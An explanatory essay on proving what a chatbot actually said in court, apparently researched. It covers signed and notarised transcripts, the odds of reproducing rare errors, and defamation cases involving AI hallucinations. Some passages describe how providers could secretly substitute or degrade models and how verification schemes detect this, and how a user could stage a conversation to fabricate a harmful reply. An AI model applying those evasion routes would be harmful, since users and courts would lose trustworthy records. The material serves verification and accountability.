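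The draft could apply if the developer claimed that the user had made her screenshot with generative AI. The developer would first need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that she had. The user would then have to persuade the judge that the screenshot was more likely than not authentic. A judge who put the chance at 30 per cent would have to exclude it. Under the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily meet this higher standard, so the user could lose the easiest way to authenticate her screenshot.

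Capra has proposed listing eight facts that could support a challenge to an item's authenticity. According to Brinsa, these include the offering party's known use of generative AI tools, a missing original file, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Any user who complains about a chatbot has used generative AI. Many will have a screenshot but no export, and the developer can cite its own log as contradicting evidence, although a court might question how independent that log is. As drafted, the list could make ordinary users' screenshots too easy to challenge.

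The draft would also treat similar forgeries differently. It would apply if the user had asked an image generator for a fake screenshot, but not if she had typed an extra zero into the page herself. Capra defended this limit by arguing that other fakes are much easier to detect, but that is doubtful for a single digit added in a browser. The draft also wouldn't cover an employee who changed 40 to 4 in the developer's database by hand, so the log would remain subject to the lower standard even if the user's screenshot had to meet the higher one.

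## Signed and notarised transcripts

No major provider appears to sign consumer chats, although a signature would show whether anyone had altered the dosage in a transcript. Xing and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model generated, in what context or when, though they did not check each provider. Four designs could fill this gap, but only message franking is already in everyday consumer use, and it protects messages between people.

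### Hashes, chains, trees and signatures

The hashes that examiners use to compare copies of a device also work on messages. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any text into a 64-character code, and the codes for "40 mg" and "4 mg" are very different.

A toy example shows how hashes can protect a whole conversation. Suppose the number 12 stands for the user's question, 40 for the reply, which gives a dose of 40, and 5 for her next question. To hash each message, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the message's number, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0, the three hashes are 12, 23 and 65. If the reply is 4 instead, they are 12, 88 and 15. This is a hash chain, because each hash depends on its own message and all the earlier ones. Anyone who wrote down the final hash, 65, can tell that the second record differs from the first, even if they kept none of the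 messages.

The toy example is easy to cheat, because a reply of 141 would also give 23. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain inside the developer's own database offers little protection by itself. An employee who changes 40 to 4 in a transcript can quickly recompute every later hash. The chain becomes useful when someone outside the company has a copy of the final hash from before the change.

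Hashes also hide short messages poorly. Someone who has the hash of "Take 40 mg" could hash the same sentence with every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matches. The usual defence is to hash a long random number, called a nonce, along with the message.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. With four conversations, the software takes the hashes of the first two and hashes them together, does the same for the last two, and then hashes the two results into a single root. To show that the second conversation is in the tree, the user needs that conversation, the hash of the first, and the combined hash of the last two. A court can recompute the root from these without reading the other three conversations. Doubling the number of conversations adds only one hash to the proof, so ten are enough for 1,024 conversations.

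The developer signs a message or a root with a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. If the developer signs "40 mg" and someone later removes the zero, the signature no longer matches. The developer could still try to disown the reply by claiming that someone had stolen its key.

A message authentication code is an alternative to a signature that takes less computation and uses the same secret key to make and check the code. Anyone who can check a code can therefore also forge one. This is harmless when the only person who needs convincing already holds the key, but it is a problem in court, where other people must be convinced too.

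### Message franking

Facebook needed message franking when it added end-to-end encryption to Messenger. An abstract in the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Seminar series* describes the problem as fake reports with no intermediary to refute them.

*SoK* (2022), a review of moderation schemes for encrypted systems, describes Facebook's solution. The sender's app creates a new key and uses it to compute an authentication code for the message. It then encrypts the message and key together and sends them through Facebook with the code. Facebook can't read the message, but it uses its own key to compute a second code, which covers the first code and details such as the sender and time. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the first code matches it. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends Facebook the text, the sender's key and both codes, and Facebook checks them.

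The scheme has to stop both senders and recipients from cheating. *Outside Looking In* (2022) explains the two guarantees this requires, which cryptographers call receiver binding and sender binding. Receiver binding prevents a recipient from reporting "40 mg" when the sender wrote "4 mg". Sender binding prevents a sender from creating a message that the recipient can read but cannot successfully report. Facebook's faster method for photographs and other attachments lacked sender binding, so an abuser could arrange for Facebook to receive a harmless attachment in place of the one the victim had seen.

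Franking also works with edited messages. Messenger users can change a message for up to 15 minutes after sending it, and Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) explains that a report still shows the company the earlier versions. A similar report about a chatbot could include the replies that the user discarded. Namavari and Ristenpart say their extension of franking to parts of conversations is efficient, and discuss how existing messaging services could adopt it.

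This works because Facebook has no stake in the message. A chatbot developer would be both the sender and the platform. If the user took a franked 40 mg reply to court, only the developer could check the code, and it could falsely report that the check had failed. A court could order the developer to hand over its key, but it might hand over a different one. An expert could expose the switch by trying the key on other users' messages, though that would take a lot of work and those users' cooperation. The developer could also produce a valid code for a 4 mg reply at any time.

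Outsiders can't use franking to verify a message, partly by design. *SoK* reports that deniability was a fundamental goal for Facebook. The recipient can convince the company that a message is genuine, but not anyone else. People who confide in a chatbot might want the same protection, since anyone who steals a signed transcript can prove that the embarrassing parts are real.

### A signature on each reply

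If the platform used a digital signature instead of its secret-key code, outsiders could check the signature too. *AEX* proposes this for APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a hosted model.

The user's software asks for a signature by adding a field to its request. If it marks the signature as required, a service that cannot sign should return an error instead of an unsigned reply. The provider puts the request and the reply into a standard format, so that differences in spacing do not matter, then hashes each one and signs the two hashes together. Anyone who has the request, the reply and the provider's public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature. Requests often contain the earlier messages in the conversation, and the signature then covers those as well.

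Chatbots usually send a long reply in pieces. AEX numbers the pieces and links them in a hash chain that starts from the request, so the user's software can detect a missing or reordered piece. The provider can also sign checkpoints. If the connection dropped after "Take 40 mg" but before the warning that followed, the software could verify the part that arrived and record that the reply ended early. The user would then have good evidence that she saw no warning, even though the developer's log might accurately include one.

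Some users reach a model through another company, such as a pharmacy with its own chatbot. The pharmacy may add instructions to the user's question or edit the model's answer. Under AEX, each company that changes something can sign a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. A chain of receipts would show that the pharmacy altered the reply, which could be important if the pharmacy and the developer blamed each other. The receipts might not show what the pharmacy changed, because they contain hashes and a short label for the type of change.

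The calculations take little time. In 100 test runs covering five kinds of request, the median time to verify a reply was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the kind. The tests ran on one computer with a simulated provider, so these times exclude ordinary network delays. However, a real model takes hundreds or thousands of times as long to write an answer as these checks took.

Keeping the signatures usable for years could be harder. Under AEX, each provider publishes its public keys on its own website and keeps old ones available for a limited period, which may end before a lawsuit begins. The user could save the key with her transcript, but she would need to prove whose key it was. An independent archive of providers' keys would solve this cheaply.

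A dishonest developer could respond to a complaint by signing a new reply that recommends 4 mg, but this would not cancel its signature on the 40 mg reply. The court would have two signed answers to the same question and would need to know whether the user had asked for both. A nonce could help settle this if her software chose a new one for every request, because the developer would find it very hard to explain two different replies signed under the same nonce.

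### One signature for the whole account

Because AEX signs each exchange separately, a user could ask the same question 50 times and keep only the worst answer and its signature. VCT, designed by Xing and colleagues, covers the entire account instead.

Each record contains a question, its answer, the time, the model settings, any attached files and the hash of the previous record. If the user edits a question or asks for another answer, VCT starts a new branch at that point and keeps the old one. The final hashes of all the branches in a conversation go into a Merkle tree, and the roots of all the conversations' trees go into a second tree for the account. In the dosage case, if the user had generated one reply with 40 mg and another with 4 mg, each would be at the end of its own branch, and the account's root would cover both.

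After each exchange, the server sends the user's device the new root, a signature on it and a proof that only the expected part of the tree has changed. The device checks this against the root it saved last time, then signs the new root. The server checks the user's signature before saving the update. From then on, the developer can't change 40 to 4 without contradicting a root that both sides have signed.

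When a conversation is deleted, VCT records the deletion by replacing the conversation's root with a new hash, computed from the old root and the time of deletion, while the server hides or erases the text. An investigator who later recovered the conversation from a phone could check it against the old root. The copy would have to be exact, because even one missing timestamp would prevent a match.

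A user with a phone and a laptop gets some further protection, because the two devices can compare their signed roots directly. If the server had shown each device a different history, the conflicting signed roots would be evidence against the developer that an outsider could check.

The prototype is fast enough for ordinary use. Xing and colleagues ran it on an Intel i7 processor, and most operations on a nearly empty account took about 0.3 milliseconds. With 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text in each exchange, additions and deletions took about 9 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 58. These figures exclude the time the model needs, network delays and writing to disk. Users would probably notice the extra round trip for their signature more than the calculations.

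With that amount of text, the 20,896 bytes of security data added 0.9 per cent to storage. When the researchers filled the records with tiny placeholders instead, the security data was the same size but amounted to 299 per cent of the text. Each exchange adds very roughly 200 bytes, so a short question and answer totalling 1,000 bytes would need about 20 per cent more space. Even that is trivial for a company that already stores the text. The measurements don't cover years of heavy use, and Xing and colleagues expect that old security data may eventually need compressing.

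VCT has a more serious weakness as evidence, because the user's device normally keeps only the latest root and its signatures, while the text stays on the server. The user can expose changes the developer makes to the text, but if the developer loses the text, she can prove only that her account had one particular history, not what was in it.

She can avoid this by making a shareable copy in advance. The software puts the exchanges she selects into a separate hash chain, and she and the server must both sign its final hash. The copy remains valid even if she later deletes the conversation. But a company that has already received her complaint might refuse to provide the server's signature.

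The user's signature may also be less independent than it looks. Xing and colleagues assume that her device signs only after making the required checks. In a consumer product, the developer usually writes the app that would make those checks and hold the key, so an update could make the app sign anything the server sent. Her signature would be more convincing if it came from software the developer did not control.

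Honest developers can benefit from signed transcripts. The first threat that Xing and colleagues list is a user who frames the server by inventing context or disclosing only selected messages. A company that signed its replies could point out that a forged screenshot had no valid signature.

### Notarised web connections

Of the four designs, only a web proof needs no change by the developer. It adds a witness to the encrypted connection that websites already use.

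That connection lets the user's browser verify that it has reached the right server, but it proves nothing to a third party, as Lauinger, Ernstberger and colleagues explain in *Janus*. Because the browser and the server share the keys that protect the messages, a user who saved the encrypted data could write a 40 mg reply herself and encrypt it just as the server would have.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested a system called TLSNotary, in which a notary service takes part in the connection:

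1. The user's software and the notary set up the connection together. Each holds part of the secret, so neither can complete it alone.
2. The software sends the question and receives the reply. The notary learns neither the text nor which website the user has contacted.
3. The notary signs a short code that fixes the contents of the session.
4. The user reveals the parts she wants to use, and a court checks them against the notary's signature and the website's public key.

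The user can't substitute her own reply because she does not control the full secret during the session. To the server, the exchange looks like an ordinary visit.

Notarisation causes a delay that a user would notice. For a 500-byte question and a 1 KB answer, a notarised call to the Ministral 8B model took about 2.93 seconds, compared with 0.90 for a direct call. Text length affects the time much more than model size does, and the smaller Ministral 3B still took 2.69 seconds. Long conversations are slower because the software resends the earlier messages with every question. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.80 seconds, the first notarised message 2.46 and the 32nd 6.61.

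Notaries also limit the amount of data per session. The public notary in these tests accepted 4 KB of outgoing data and 16 KB of incoming data, while the researchers' own notary accepted 64 KB each way. Xing and colleagues used a question of about 4 KB and an answer of about 16 KB as a realistic example, which would fill the public notary's allowance even with no earlier messages in the conversation. Lauinger and colleagues' faster method still took 6.7 seconds to verify 8 KB of private data. Grigor and colleagues tested APIs, but a consumer chat page typically loads far more data than an API call.

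The greatest weakness is the notary. If it helped the user cheat, or if someone stole its signing key, a 40 mg reply that the developer never sent could be certified. A developer would reasonably want to know who ran the notary and who paid for it. Grigor and colleagues suggest using a public service run by an independent organisation, splitting the job among several notaries, or running the notary in secure hardware. The hardware option increased the time for a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

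The proofs also do not guarantee that a reply is recent. A user could notarise a reply in March, fall ill in June after following different advice, and present the March reply as the cause. A trusted timestamp on each proof would prevent this.

Grigor and colleagues designed the system mainly for AI agents, where the company operating the agent might secretly change the model's answer. They demonstrated it with VeriTrade, a trading agent that supplies a proof with each decision. Obtaining a notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which hardly matters for an agent that trades only occasionally. If a similar agent made an unauthorised purchase, the proof could show whether the purchase came from the model's original answer or from a change the operator made to it.

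Signed and notarised transcripts depend on the model's developer behaving correctly, which is the point at issue when a user blames the developer. They still keep much of their value as proof. If the developer's server sent a reply with the figure 40 mg through a notarised connection, the developer can't credibly deny it later, whatever its motives were at the time.

### Who has to cooperate, and who can cheat

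The designs differ most in whose help the user needs at the time of the chat.

| Design | Who must cooperate | Who can check the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message franking | The sender's app and the platform | Only the platform | A few short codes per message |
| AEX | The provider, and software that saves its signatures | Anyone with the exchange and the provider's public key | About 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify a reply in a simulation |
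| VCT | The provider and the user's device | Anyone with the shared copy and both public keys | About 9 milliseconds for a typical update, and 0.9 per cent more storage with long texts |
| Web proof | The user's software and a notary | Anyone who trusts the notary | About 2.93 seconds for a short call instead of 0.90 |

None of these schemes lets a dishonest user change 4 mg to 40 mg unless the notary helps her. She can still stage a conversation by telling the chatbot to reply "Take 40 mg" to her next message. Under AEX, the signed request would include that instruction if her software resent the earlier messages. Under VCT, the instruction would be in the same branch as the reply. With a web proof, she could try to reveal the reply and hide the instruction, so a court would need rules about how much she must disclose.

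A dishonest developer can't quietly rewrite a reply once the user holds a signature or a web proof, but it could make the original record differ from what the user saw. For example, its app might display 40 mg while its server signed a record containing 4 mg. Independent software that compared the signed text with the words on the screen would catch this, but the developer's own app might not. A web proof would record what the server sent, though it too can miss a change the app makes before displaying the text.

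Collusion between the user and the developer matters when the victim is a third party. A man who discussed hurting his neighbour with a chatbot might be as keen as the developer to replace the conversation with a harmless one. Under AEX, the developer could sign the replacement without his help, and under VCT, the two could sign a new history together. A web proof would not stop them either, because the server could send him the harmless conversation and an honest notary would certify it.

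None of these designs solves that problem. Xing and colleagues leave collusion out of their security analysis. Either side can cheat in their threat model, but in their list of limitations they assume "honest-but-curious" participants, who follow the rules while trying to learn secrets. Grigor and colleagues also exclude collusion with the outside services an agent uses.

Depositing a hash of the conversation with an outsider at the time of the chat would help, because a conversation the colluders substituted later would not match the hash. Xing and colleagues describe VCT's signed root as "publicly anchored", but don't explain where. A deposit would not expose a false record that the two had agreed on beforehand.

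### Users who recorded nothing

Most people have no reason to collect evidence when they ask a chatbot about medicine or table salt. Message franking handles this well for messages between people, because the app saves the necessary codes automatically and someone who never expected abuse can still report it. Consumer apps would need to save AEX signatures automatically too. VCT would protect unsuspecting users if the developer turned it on by default, but they would still depend on the server for the text.

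To capture a conversation as it happens, a user would have to switch on a web proof before asking her question, and hardly anyone would accept the delay just in case. If the chat were still in her account after the harm, she could open it through a notarised connection and obtain proof of what the server displayed that day. This is stronger than a screen recording because the court need not trust her computer, and it prevents the developer from changing its story afterwards. Like a recording, though, it would not show whether the log had been changed before that day.

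A developer could protect these users without asking them to do anything. Each day, it could put a hash of every new conversation into a Merkle tree, with a nonce to prevent guessing, and deposit the root with an independent body. Proving that a conversation belongs to a tree of about a million takes only 20 hashes. If the dosage dispute reached court two years later, an expert could check whether the developer's log had changed since the day of the chat. The check would not detect a log that was wrong from the start, and would be useless if the developer had deleted the conversation and no one else had a copy.

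## What a genuine transcript does not prove

Suppose the signature is valid, the deposited hash matches, and everyone accepts that the developer's server sent the user a reply recommending 40 mg. That reply is only one of many the system could have given, so we can ask how often it would give the same one again, which nobody asks about a person who sent a threat. The transcript leaves out the records needed to work out which replies were possible and how likely each was.

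### One reply, several possible systems

The AEX proposal concedes that the words its signatures cover could have come from a different model or from hidden instructions. Where the words came from can affect whom the user should sue. If a pharmacy built its chatbot on the developer's model and typed a wrong dose into the hidden instructions, the user would have a better claim against the pharmacy than against the developer.

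Sampling settings can also greatly change the odds of a bad answer without any change to the model. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the temperature setting controls how often a lower-scoring token is chosen. If the only candidates are "4" and the wrong answer "40", the chance of "40" is 1/(1 + e^(d/T)), where d is how far its score falls below that of "4" and T is the temperature. With a gap of about 6.9, "40" appears about once in 1,000 replies at a temperature of 1, once in 200 at 1.3, and once in 19,000 at 0.7. Some services also discard unlikely tokens before choosing. A filter that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent, would leave only "4" in this example, so the error could not occur.

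Even the correct model name may not identify exactly what ran. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking what a provider ran, reports that some companies serving the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version by only 61 to 72 per cent on a rough measure of tool use. It also describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Anyone harmed by such an answer would have had genuine output from the advertised model, but a test after the repair would have found nothing wrong.

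Outsiders can sometimes detect a substituted model by comparing a service's answers with those of a trusted copy. One test that Karvonen and colleagues discuss compares a single answer to each prompt with about 100 from the copy, but it could not reliably distinguish a model from a version of it compressed to 8-bit numbers. The test would also examine the service as it runs today, which may differ from the one that answered the user.

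### Why running the prompt again seldom settles it

The obvious check is to ask the question again, as the doctors in the bromide case did. A bad answer on the second try shows that the system can make the mistake. A good answer is much harder to interpret, partly because there is some randomness in how the service picks its words.

Replies can vary even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks,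 and the rest of the reply builds on that choice. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical runs of a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. Special software can remove much of this variation, but only on fixed hardware.

The person repeating the question may also lack some of the original input. Suppose the error normally occurs once in 1,000 replies, but an earlier conversation about another drug, saved in the system's memory, raises the rate to once in 20. The error would almost certainly appear in a hundred runs with that memory in place, but probably not in a hundred runs from a new account.

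Typing the same questions in the same order doesn't restore the context either, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. If the original chatbot misread the name of the medicine in its first answer and the new one reads it correctly, the user's second question follows a different conversation. A proper test would insert the original replies as well as the questions, which an ordinary chat page may not allow.

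Finally, the model may have changed or disappeared. Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023 and merged it into Gemini in February 2024. Someone who tries to reproduce a mistake attributed to Bard by using Gemini today is testing a different system. The developer may have kept the old model, but outsiders usually can't run it.

### How many runs it takes

Rare errors are hard to reproduce even when the original system is intact. If a harmful answer appears once in 1,000 runs on average and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is 0.999^*n*. For 100 runs, that chance is about 90 per cent. An investigator would need 2,995 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer at least once.

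| How often the error occurs | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

At 30 seconds a try, 2,995 runs would take a user about 25 hours. The same runs would cost a developer little. At 500 tokens each, 2,995 replies come to about 1.5 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million.

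A few failed attempts to reproduce an error should hardly change anyone's mind about whether it happened. Suppose a judge thinks an unsigned screenshot is equally likely to be a forgery or to show a genuine error that the model makes once in 1,000 runs. If the user forged it and the model never makes the error, 100 test runs are certain to be clean. If the screenshot is genuine, there is still a 90 per cent chance that all 100 will be clean. After 100 clean runs, the judge's estimate that it is genuine should fall from 50 per cent to about 47.5.

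When a screenshot is unsigned, developers can reasonably argue that the rarer an error is, the more likely a screenshot of it is forged. If a million people ask the question and one in 1,000 gets the bad answer, there are about 1,000 real victims, and a few forgers make little difference. If the error occurs once in a million replies, there is about one real victim, whom two or three forgers would outnumber. Thousands of clean runs on the original system are therefore a good reason to examine an unsigned screenshot more closely, but not to doubt that the developer sent a reply bearing its valid signature.

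A single bad reply is equally poor evidence of how often the system goes wrong, because people who received safe answers have no reason to complain. If ten million people asked about the medicine and the error occurred once in a million replies, about ten of them could produce a validly signed transcript of it. To measure the error rate, someone has to count failures over many runs. Three bad answers in 3,000 runs would put the rate between roughly 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 340, with 95 per cent confidence.

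### Replaying a reply with the same random seed

A fresh run uses new random numbers, which is why it may miss an error that really happened. DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", reuses the old ones. Software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The main version of the method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

1. The verifier loads a trusted copy of the model, with the claimed weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), numerical precision and sampling settings.
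2. The verifier feeds in the prompt together with the whole reply and obtains the model's scores at every position. This is faster than writing a new reply, and one unexpected token does not throw off the comparison at later positions.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the random noise from the seed, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score. The token with the highest total is the one the model should have chosen.
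4. The verifier measures how far the total for the reply's actual token falls below the highest total. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps that harmless rounding differences produce.

In the dosage case, suppose the model gives "4" a score of 3.0 and "40" a score of 1.0, at a temperature of 1. The noise from the seed adds 0.2 to the first and 3.2 to the second, making the totals 3.2 and 4.2. The model should have written "40", even though "4" is normally more likely. If the developer's log has "4" at that position, a tiny rounding difference would not explain the gap of 1.0 between the totals.

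Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 prompts. The provider's tokens exactly matched the verifier's more than 98 per cent of the time. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished almost perfectly between a normal model and one compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes took more text to detect. Compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed for several kinds of hardware that an honest provider might use, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one Qwen model. A different way of combining the scores could.

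In these tests the researchers judged batches of text, and they caution that a single token seldom carries enough evidence for a reliable decision. A dispute over one digit in a short reply is therefore harder to settle than the cases they solved. An expert could still report which record fits the seed better, and a large gap at exactly the disputed digit would be suspicious.

The developer would also need to have fixed the seed before the dispute began. Otherwise it could generate a new 4 mg reply, save the new seed, and present the two as the original record, and the replay would match. Signing the seed along with the reply, or including it in a daily deposit with an independent body, would prevent this.

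A variant called Activation-DiFR needs no shared seed. The provider saves short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and a verifier with the same model recomputes them. Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it is weaker evidence that the model wrote the words. A dishonest provider could type any reply, run the correct model over the text, and save valid fingerprints.

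The larger obstacle for users is that both versions require the model's weights. A developer can therefore check its own service, and anyone can check an open-weight model, whose weights are public, but outsiders cannot check a closed one. Token-DiFR also requires the sampling code and the seed, except at temperature zero, where sampling is not random. A dishonest provider could behave well at temperature zero and cheat at other settings. The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies.

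### Auditing a model that stays secret

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a provider without seeing its weights. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run. With each reply, it sends the user a hash of the scores the model produced when choosing each token. It keeps the scores themselves, which take up about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models.

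An auditor then sends questions while posing as an ordinary customer, and after receiving a reply reveals who it is and demands a proof. The provider must use verifiable computation, which proves that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The proof shows how far the saved scores lie from those of the published model. Rounding in honest runs produces small distances, while a cheaper model or cruder arithmetic produces more large ones. With LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded a chosen limit for 0.017 per cent of tokens in honest runs, 1.7 per cent with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11 per cent with a smaller model.

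An audit of one reply detected a substituted model between 42 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. It detected 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of the time. The estimated false alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, so a positive result would be strong evidence of cheating. A negative result would still leave considerable doubt about that reply, because the audit can miss both kinds of change.

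The system makes up for this by auditing many replies. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and an audit has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the cheating when it checks one of them, a random audit catches the provider once in 1,000 tries on average. By the same arithmetic as for rare errors, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider at least once.

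For an honest provider, saving the scores slowed the service by 1 per cent or less. In the prototype, which ran the proofs in secure hardware, each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the reply itself. A reply written in five seconds would take about half an hour to 75 minutes to prove, which is acceptable in a lawsuit. Purely cryptographic proofs would be far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a medium-sized model.

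Guo and colleagues designed this to catch providers who cheat to save money, and they assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of requests. A company that alters one embarrassing record after a complaint falls outside that assumption. Their design also treats the customer's question as the model's whole input, so it would need to be extended to cover a system prompt or stored memory, either of which could lead an unaltered model to recommend 40 mg. The provider may also delete the saved scores after a set period if nobody has asked for an audit, which could be too soon for someone whose illness develops over three months.

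An outside user can meet few of the requirements of either method.

| Requirement | Method that needs it | Can an outside user meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The complete input | Both | Only the visible part, unless the provider reveals the rest |
| The model's weights | DiFR | Only for open-weight models |
| The sampling code and random seed | Token-DiFR | Only if the provider shares them, or at temperature zero |
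| A hash of the model, published in advance | IMMACULATE | No, the provider must publish it |
| Saved scores and a proof | IMMACULATE | No, though the user can keep the hash that came with the reply |
| Ordinary test questions | Both, for spot checks | Yes |

A court or regulator could learn more than the transcript shows by requiring the developer to preserve the model, the full input and the seed, and to let an independent expert, bound by confidentiality, rerun the exchange. The rerun would show whether the named model produced those words from that input and seed. To find out how often the model makes the mistake, the expert would still need thousands of runs.

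### When a company blames the prompt

Companies have often responded to damaging outputs by accusing the complainant of coaxing them out of the chatbot. In the news organisations' copyright case, OpenAI accused the New York Times of manipulating its prompts. In a February 2024 motion, OpenAI alleged that the Times had fed ChatGPT passages from its own articles and made tens of thousands of attempts to get copies. The Times answered that it had simply been looking for evidence of copying.

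Both sides could be right. If a chatbot continues an article word for word, well past the passage in the prompt, the model has very probably memorised the text, however many attempts it took. The number of attempts matters more for estimating how often ordinary readers would receive a free copy. In a related ruling on authors' claims in October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein focused on the content of the outputs. He compared ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's books with the originals and decided that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025).

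Google made a similar accusation against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued it for defamation in October 2025. He listed 22 false outputs, including claims that he had committed sexual assault and shot a man. According to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025), Google blamed his "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objected that he had not supplied the exact prompts. Particle News' *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes* reports that Google could not replicate many of the prompts in its consumer products. Google also pointed out that Gemma, one of the models he named, is an open model separate from the Gemini app.

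That last distinction matters for attribution because, if a false statement came from Gemma, a failure to reproduce it in the Gemini app would prove very little. Because Gemma is open, an independent expert could test it more easily than the other models, provided that Starbuck kept the prompt, the version and the settings. Google's complaint about the missing prompts is fair, since the reply would mean something very different if the prompt had asked for an invented scandal.

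Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At that stage a Delaware court has to draw reasonable inferences in favour of the person suing, so she could not assume that Starbuck had manipulated the inputs. The ruling does not decide whether he did, and it leaves the circumstances to discovery.

Adams also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the AI's own "admissions". According to the complaint, these were that Google's AI was deliberately biased against him and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams considered it at least possible that the AI tracks its users and understands its own design. But these admissions are weak evidence, like a chatbot's summary of its own past conversations, because a language model can produce a seven-digit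 figure without access to usage records. Google's logs would be a much better source for the number.

### Words that appeared only once

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company could cite two failed attempts to reproduce the error. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had filed against Washington's attorney general. He first pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. In a new conversation he gave only a web address. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online, but when Riehl entered the address again, it invented a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's.

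The next day Riehl and Walters each re-entered the inputs word for word, and the mistake did not recur. OpenAI emphasised that there was no evidence of ChatGPT repeating the error. But if an error has a one-in-10 chance of appearing in each attempt, two attempts will both miss it 81 per cent of the time. The full error was also harder to reproduce because it had two steps: Walters's name came up only after ChatGPT had invented the embezzlement. If the invented case appeared in one conversation in 10, and his name in one in 10 of those, the two men had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing the full error again.

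OpenAI produced its log of the conversation, so nobody needed a re-run to establish what ChatGPT had written. OpenAI also supplied an affidavit and an expert report identifying the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet access. Riehl's screenshots could not have provided this kind of attribution evidence.

Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, argued that OpenAI had made the false statements to a third party, Riehl, and that accusing someone of a crime is libellous without proof of any particular loss. On this view, showing the words to one reader once is enough. Walters lost in May 2025 for other reasons. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court found that Riehl had not believed the output, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had admitted suffering no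 harm. Goldman does not list the failed re-runs among the court's grounds.

A user who believed the 40 mg reply and took the dose would be in a stronger position on belief and harm. She would still have to show fault, where the error rate matters. The court rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent merely because it knew ChatGPT could make mistakes, since that rule would make it liable for every error, however careful it had been. If a million people asked about the medicine and one in 1,000 received the wrong dose, about 1,000 people would have been put in danger, and a jury might well think that a careful company would have noticed. An error that occurred once in 100 million replies would be much harder to blame on carelessness, but her signed transcript would look the same at either rate.

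Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that the same falsehood reached several people. It sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the customers said Google searches had shown that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed, and when Wolf River's executives searched, they found the false claims in Google's AI-generated results.

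It would be hard to argue that customers had used clever prompting if they had simply looked up a contractor. Repeated searches also help show how often the error occurs. If an executive ran five independent searches and saw the falsehood each time, an error rate below 55 per cent would be hard to believe, because even a 55 per cent rate would produce five in a row only about one time in 20. But the searches would not be independent if Google had stored one summary and shown it to everyone.

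A false statement can also disappear after it has caused harm. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, sued Google over an AI-generated summary that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. He alleges in the suit that the summary led to the cancellation of a concert, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the summary no longer appears, so repeating the search now would not show what the concert's organisers saw.

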